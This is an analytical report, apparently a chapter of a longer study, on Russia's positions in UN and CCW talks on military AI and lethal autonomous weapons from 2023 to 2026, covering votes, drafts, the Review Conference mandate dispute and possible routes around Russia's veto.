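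Russia rejects the summits themselves. Vorontsov complained in October 2025 that a narrow circle of states was developing standards "behind closed doors" to present to everyone else for approval. He also objected to reports from expert bodies connected with the process, which he considered biased. He was right that rules for military AI will be worth less if a major developer of such weapons has had no say in them. But he exaggerated in claiming that the overwhelming majority of UN members did not take part, since more than 90 governments sent representatives to the summit in South Korea.

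Five weeks after Vorontsov's speech, Russia voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI. In the resolution, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals and possible next steps. This would have moved the discussion from an invitation-only summit to a UN process without committing any state to a treaty. Russia's opposition suggests that exclusion was not its main objection.

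Vorontsov named two forums that Russia would accept, the CCW's group of experts and the UN Disarmament Commission. He expected "substantive results by the end of 2026" from the group of experts. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to restrain autonomous weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The Disarmament Commission is an advisory body that also works by consensus, and Vorontsov recommended it because this would ensure that the views of all member states counted.

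The Commission is no more inclusive than the General Assembly, where every UN member also has a vote. The practical difference is that Russia could block a recommendation in the Commission. The six votes since 2023 lend some support to the usual argument for consensus, that rules achieve little without the major military powers. Large majorities have not visibly changed Russia's position on autonomous weapons, and Russia made its 2026 statement on nuclear weapons in a document it wrote alone.

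### Russia's own AI resolution

In late November 2026 the UN's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft text on AI that expressly excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, the 13-point draft holds that AI should not become the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies, and calls for better access for developing countries. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the draft also supports two new UN bodies for civilian AI, an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. *Kommersant* quotes a passage on respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, presented the result as a victory for countries that want a digital future without orders from a handful of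 states and corporations, and accused Western governments of trying to prevent it.

The UN counted 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media reported the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. On the UN's figures, fewer than half of the participating delegations supported the text, which passed because abstentions don't count. Mexico's resolution on nuclear command had won 118 votes a year earlier despite Russia's opposition.

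The military exclusion by itself means little. The first General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, also covered only non-military uses. Governments often separate the two subjects because different ministries and UN committees handle them, and because a civilian text is more likely to be adopted if it leaves out weapons.

The draft weakens one of Russia's arguments, however. Russia had told the First Committee in 2025 that states could not sensibly make commitments about AI in nuclear command without a shared definition of AI, yet it did not treat the lack of a definition as an obstacle to a resolution on governing civilian AI. Russia could fairly reply that a promise about nuclear forces needs exact terms, while a text about access and development does not. But that is a reason to write the military definitions soon, and Russia has mostly used the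 lack of them as a reason to wait.

The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. If it passes, it will not affect Svod, the drones Russia uses in Ukraine, or anything connected to a nuclear launch.

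## 2023 to 2026: the Geneva talks end without a mandate to negotiate a treaty

In September 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed on a set of draft rules in the convention's group of experts. These were the "substantive results" that the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov had expected from the group. Two months later most of the parties wanted to turn the draft into a treaty, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

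### Three years of drafting

In November 2023, the parties instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a manual, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept the task. They put off the argument over a treaty until the convention's Review Conference in November 2026.

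The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, according to an automatic transcript of his remarks to a preparatory committee in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). From the second session of 2024, delegations worked on a "rolling text" that he kept revising. A year later they were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). But support for the text was growing. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of it.

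The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined bans with regulation. It would have banned any use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. For other autonomous weapons, states "should" restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that someone can switch it off or it disables itself.

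Russia had accepted in 2021 that limits on targets, time and area could be useful. The draft was also less strict than many campaigners wanted. For example, it would have required a commander who sent a weapon to search a valley for armoured vehicles to limit the search, but no clause clearly required anyone to be watching when the weapon found a target beside a bus.

### What the group cut

In den Bosch issued three more versions in 2026, on 5 June, 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The last came out during the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the closing day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything.

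It did agree, late that night. The report is officially dated Friday 4 September, but In den Bosch had stopped the clock, and AFP's article in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to Saturday.

The table compares the December draft with the September text. The September column is based on what delegates said in open session, except for the ethics row, which is based on press reports.

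| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" | Unclear |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | No such paragraph | Unnamed delegations objected to "shall" |
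| Reliability | States should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and effects | States should ensure that people can understand them | Unclear; the chairman said that understanding is hard to ensure |
| Ethics | A person assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations" | Fewer provisions on ethics | The United States and Russia, according to the *Washington Post* |
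| Reach of humanitarian law | Applies "regardless of the technology used" | No reference to technology | Unclear; the chairman said that some rules cover only specific weapons |

A small change in the wording on human control means that "human" now describes only the judgment. That leaves room for the "upper-level control system" that Russia had proposed in 2019 as an alternative to a human operator. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it considered the text clear that people exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. If Greece was right, the change weakened the text less than the new phrase alone would imply.

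Like Russia, Türkiye wanted to keep the commitment small. Hours before the group adopted the report, the Turkish delegate said that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

The paragraph on making and transferring weapons was probably the biggest loss, because most of the remaining bans concern only use. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore dropped the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons reaching the wrong hands. The deletion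 brought the draft closer to Russia's 2022 paper, whose prohibitions covered only use.

There were probably other cuts. On 3 September the substantive part of the report ran to at least paragraph 47, but the next afternoon Türkiye's delegate cited paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations. The numbers alone don't show what was cut, because In den Bosch may have merged some paragraphs.

It is harder to establish who was responsible. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on three sources and on documents, that American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight. NV's summary doesn't distinguish Russia's deletions from those of the United States. In open session, Austria blamed fundamental last-minute changes on "a few delegations", which it didn't name. The chairman moved discussion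 of the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September, so the open sessions included little of the bargaining over them.

Russia's earlier papers make it a plausible source of some of the cuts. In 2021 it had argued that the principles of humanity couldn't by themselves justify restricting a weapon, and in 2025 it had objected to "reliability" as a concept unrelated to law. In den Bosch mentioned a very similar complaint on 3 September, that some terms in the draft were not agreed terms in humanitarian law. But he didn't say who had made it, and it could also have come from American negotiators.

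### What Russia accepted in September

Russia joined the consensus on a description of autonomous weapons that is much wider than its own. Russia's 2019 definition left out munitions and all unmanned aircraft. The group's description depends on what a system can do. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch said on record that he read it as including any system capable of identifying, selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for.

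He also explained an exception. If the planners of an attack have picked a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, a weapon sent against that group seems to fall outside the description. The description applies if they name only a class of targets, such as any armoured vehicle in the valley, and the weapon chooses among them.

Under this description, the V2U, the Russian attack drone that Ukraine has recovered with no means of communication on board, would count as an autonomous weapon if its software chooses targets. The description weakens Russia's old argument that states can't regulate what they can't define. But it is provisional, because states may still change it or exclude some types of system, and the report is not binding.

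The report's two final recommendations were that the Review Conference endorse the draft rules and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Austria wanted the conference to use the draft as the basis for negotiating a treaty, and warned that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing.

### Russia's case

At the preparatory committee in September, Russia's delegate called the CCW "the best possible platform", welcomed the report and promised to work constructively on a new mandate. But the delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Vorontsov had used almost the same words in October 2025. Russia's representative had also opposed binding measures at UN talks on military AI earlier in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

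On 19 October *Kommersant* quoted Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, as saying that Russia did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" that wanted an "immediate ban" on autonomous weapons. He said that international law already contains a wide range of restrictions that make warfare more humane, and that the United States also rejected limits and bans on these weapons.

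Postnikov's criticism did not fairly describe the main proposals, though it fits some campaigners better. The states pressing hardest for a treaty were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which are not a radical group. They asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, so the ban would not have been immediate. The draft rules that Austria wanted to use as a starting point would have banned only weapons and uses that break humanitarian law, and regulated the rest.

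Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, had defended Russia's record on different grounds, saying that it consistently stressed the human role in military AI. Russia's statements do stress that role. Even while rejecting new limits in September, the Russian delegate called human control important for compliance with the law. But the states in Geneva already mostly agreed on that, and Kozyulin's defence does not resolve their disagreement over whether control should be a common legal duty.

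### Russia blocks the agenda

On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference, released a draft mandate. It called for 15 days of negotiations on a protocol in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft treaty by the end. This gave the parties a year longer than the seven states had wanted, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026). Løvold writes a newsletter on the laws of war and plainly favours a treaty. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee.

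The conference had to adopt an agenda before it could discuss Schialer's draft, and for years Russia had made agendas hard to adopt. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the annual meeting restricted observers, so delegations had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reported that its president had taken the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and that delegations skipped the general debate.

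On 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the Review Conference, two smaller CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had set conditions for observers, which *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes from the recorded sessions. Observers could speak only in one block at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole block would stop.

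Russia was mainly objecting to the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A government may reasonably complain when another delegation uses a meeting on mines to talk about something else, though Russia's use of mines and drones in Ukraine is relevant to the CCW. The remedy was much harder to defend, because one complaint from Russia would have silenced every observer, including the Red Cross and the campaign groups. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty.

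The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the same dispute disrupted the first day. Delegations lost time they could have spent on Schialer's draft, but the dispute didn't take up the whole week. By Tuesday, Pakistan was telling delegates that the conference's decision on autonomous weapons would determine whether the convention remained credible.

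### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Most of the parties supported negotiations. *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the opening day published in The Moscow Times, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that during the week a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

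The parties then worked on the wording in private. Løvold's account of how it changed is the most detailed available, but it relies partly on unnamed delegates.

| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
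| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the requirement that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text within 90 minutes. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together for weakening the text during the week, but attributes these last objections to Russia alone. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

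Public sources confirm the result and the main positions, but not who objected to which wording. *Kommersant* reported that the conference ended at about five in the morning on 21 November, after delegates had worked on the wording until the end. It said Russia, the United States, Israel and several other countries considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive.

The mandate, as Løvold quotes it, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to *Kommersant*'s summary of a Reuters report, states will work on this for the next two years, and it is still undecided whether the result will be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s judgement that the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations".

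The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggest, because diplomats also use "elaborate" for treaties. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-backed resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states finished that convention in 2024. The CCW's parties, however, only have to produce an instrument, so either a binding protocol or a list of good practices in 2028 would satisfy their new mandate. The mandate also requires consensus, so Russia could block both without violating it.

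The parties made one small gain in three years. The group's 2023 task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and its new task is to work on the instrument itself, without any commitment to bans or restrictions.

### Why did Russia refuse?

Russia's stated reason, that existing law is enough, doesn't fully explain why it refused even to start negotiations in the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had qualified the draft so heavily that the new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". A state that objected only to new law could have negotiated that text and vetoed the result if the others went further.

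The war in Ukraine has probably made Russia less willing to accept restrictions on autonomous weapons, though no public document shows a Russian official giving this as the reason. Russia is developing the V2U, wants software that recommends targets, and needs weapons that work when Ukraine jams their radio links. A binding rule on human control could restrict all of this. But military advantage can't be the original reason for Russia's position, because Russia already opposed binding rules in 2017, long before the V2U. Russia was also behind Ukraine in controlling drones in early 2025, and a country that is behind might gain from limits on its enemy.

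Russia's distrust of rules written by Western governments, which Vorontsov had voiced in 2025, explains the dispute over observers better than it explains the refusal to negotiate. Schialer's mandate came from Peru, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that wanted to go faster, while the United States was on Russia's side. China, which was not a leading opponent either, told the preparatory committee that it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention if the parties agreed on them by consensus.

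American opposition made Russia's position easier to maintain, and Postnikov made sure to mention it. But it can't be the cause, since Russia also opposed binding rules in years when the United States was more flexible. In 2022, for example, the United States was open to a mixture of bans and regulations while Russia was holding up the talks. In December 2024 Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons and the United States did not. If Løvold's account of the last night is right, Russia also raised the final objections itself when it could have left them to the Americans.

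A concern for sovereignty fits Russia's statements well. Russia has said since 2019 that each state should choose how to control its own weapons, and it repeated this in September 2026. Defense One published a similar explanation in 2017, that Russia treats nations' freedom to choose their own military course as a cornerstone of international order. Yet Russia supports binding agreements on information security and weapons in space, which would also limit what states may do. It seems to defend its sovereignty most when other states are writing the rules and Russia already has weapons that the rules could restrict.

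Russia's wish to keep a veto explains more of its record than any other motive. It accounts for Russia's praise of the CCW, its warnings against other forums, and its preference for mandates that lead to more discussion. It also explains why Russia joined the consensus in September and November, since neither text committed it to anything it couldn't block later. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned from "an aspiration" into a requirement, which leaves the convention open to this kind of use.

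Judging by its conduct, Russia most likely wants a veto to keep control over decisions about its weapons, and the war has given it more to lose by giving up that control. The report about missing instructions, if true, shows only that Moscow had decided against negotiations before its delegation heard the concessions.

### Routes around the veto

Supporters of a treaty began discussing alternatives before the conference opened. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like the ones that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Willing governments would write the text and invite others to join. This is the quickest route, and nobody could block it, but some government would have to lead and pay for it.

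The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote a few days later. The 163 votes in October 2026 suggest that a majority for negotiations is within reach, although some states that support a non-binding resolution would hesitate to support treaty talks that the United States and Russia oppose.

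Stop Killer Robots points to a third possibility, in the CCW itself. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and the campaign counted 66 that were ready to negotiate, one more than needed. Some of those governments may still not want to use this procedure to get around Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it could veto any protocol the conference produced, even if it couldn't prevent the conference.

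The main objection to all of these routes is that the countries making the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay out, as the biggest military powers stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, because of the danger from Russia, Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty. A government that fears a Russian attack would have similar doubts about giving up weapons that keep working under jamming.

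Supporters can reply that waiting for the main producers lets them control the timetable, and that some may join later. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty late, in 2020. A treaty would also bind many countries that buy autonomous weapons or might soon build them, and it could restore the paragraph on making and transferring these weapons that the group of experts dropped.

The effect on Russia's own weapons would be small, at least at first. A ban on transfers restrains only the governments that accept it, and Russia's V2U drone contains an American computer mounted on a Chinese circuit board.
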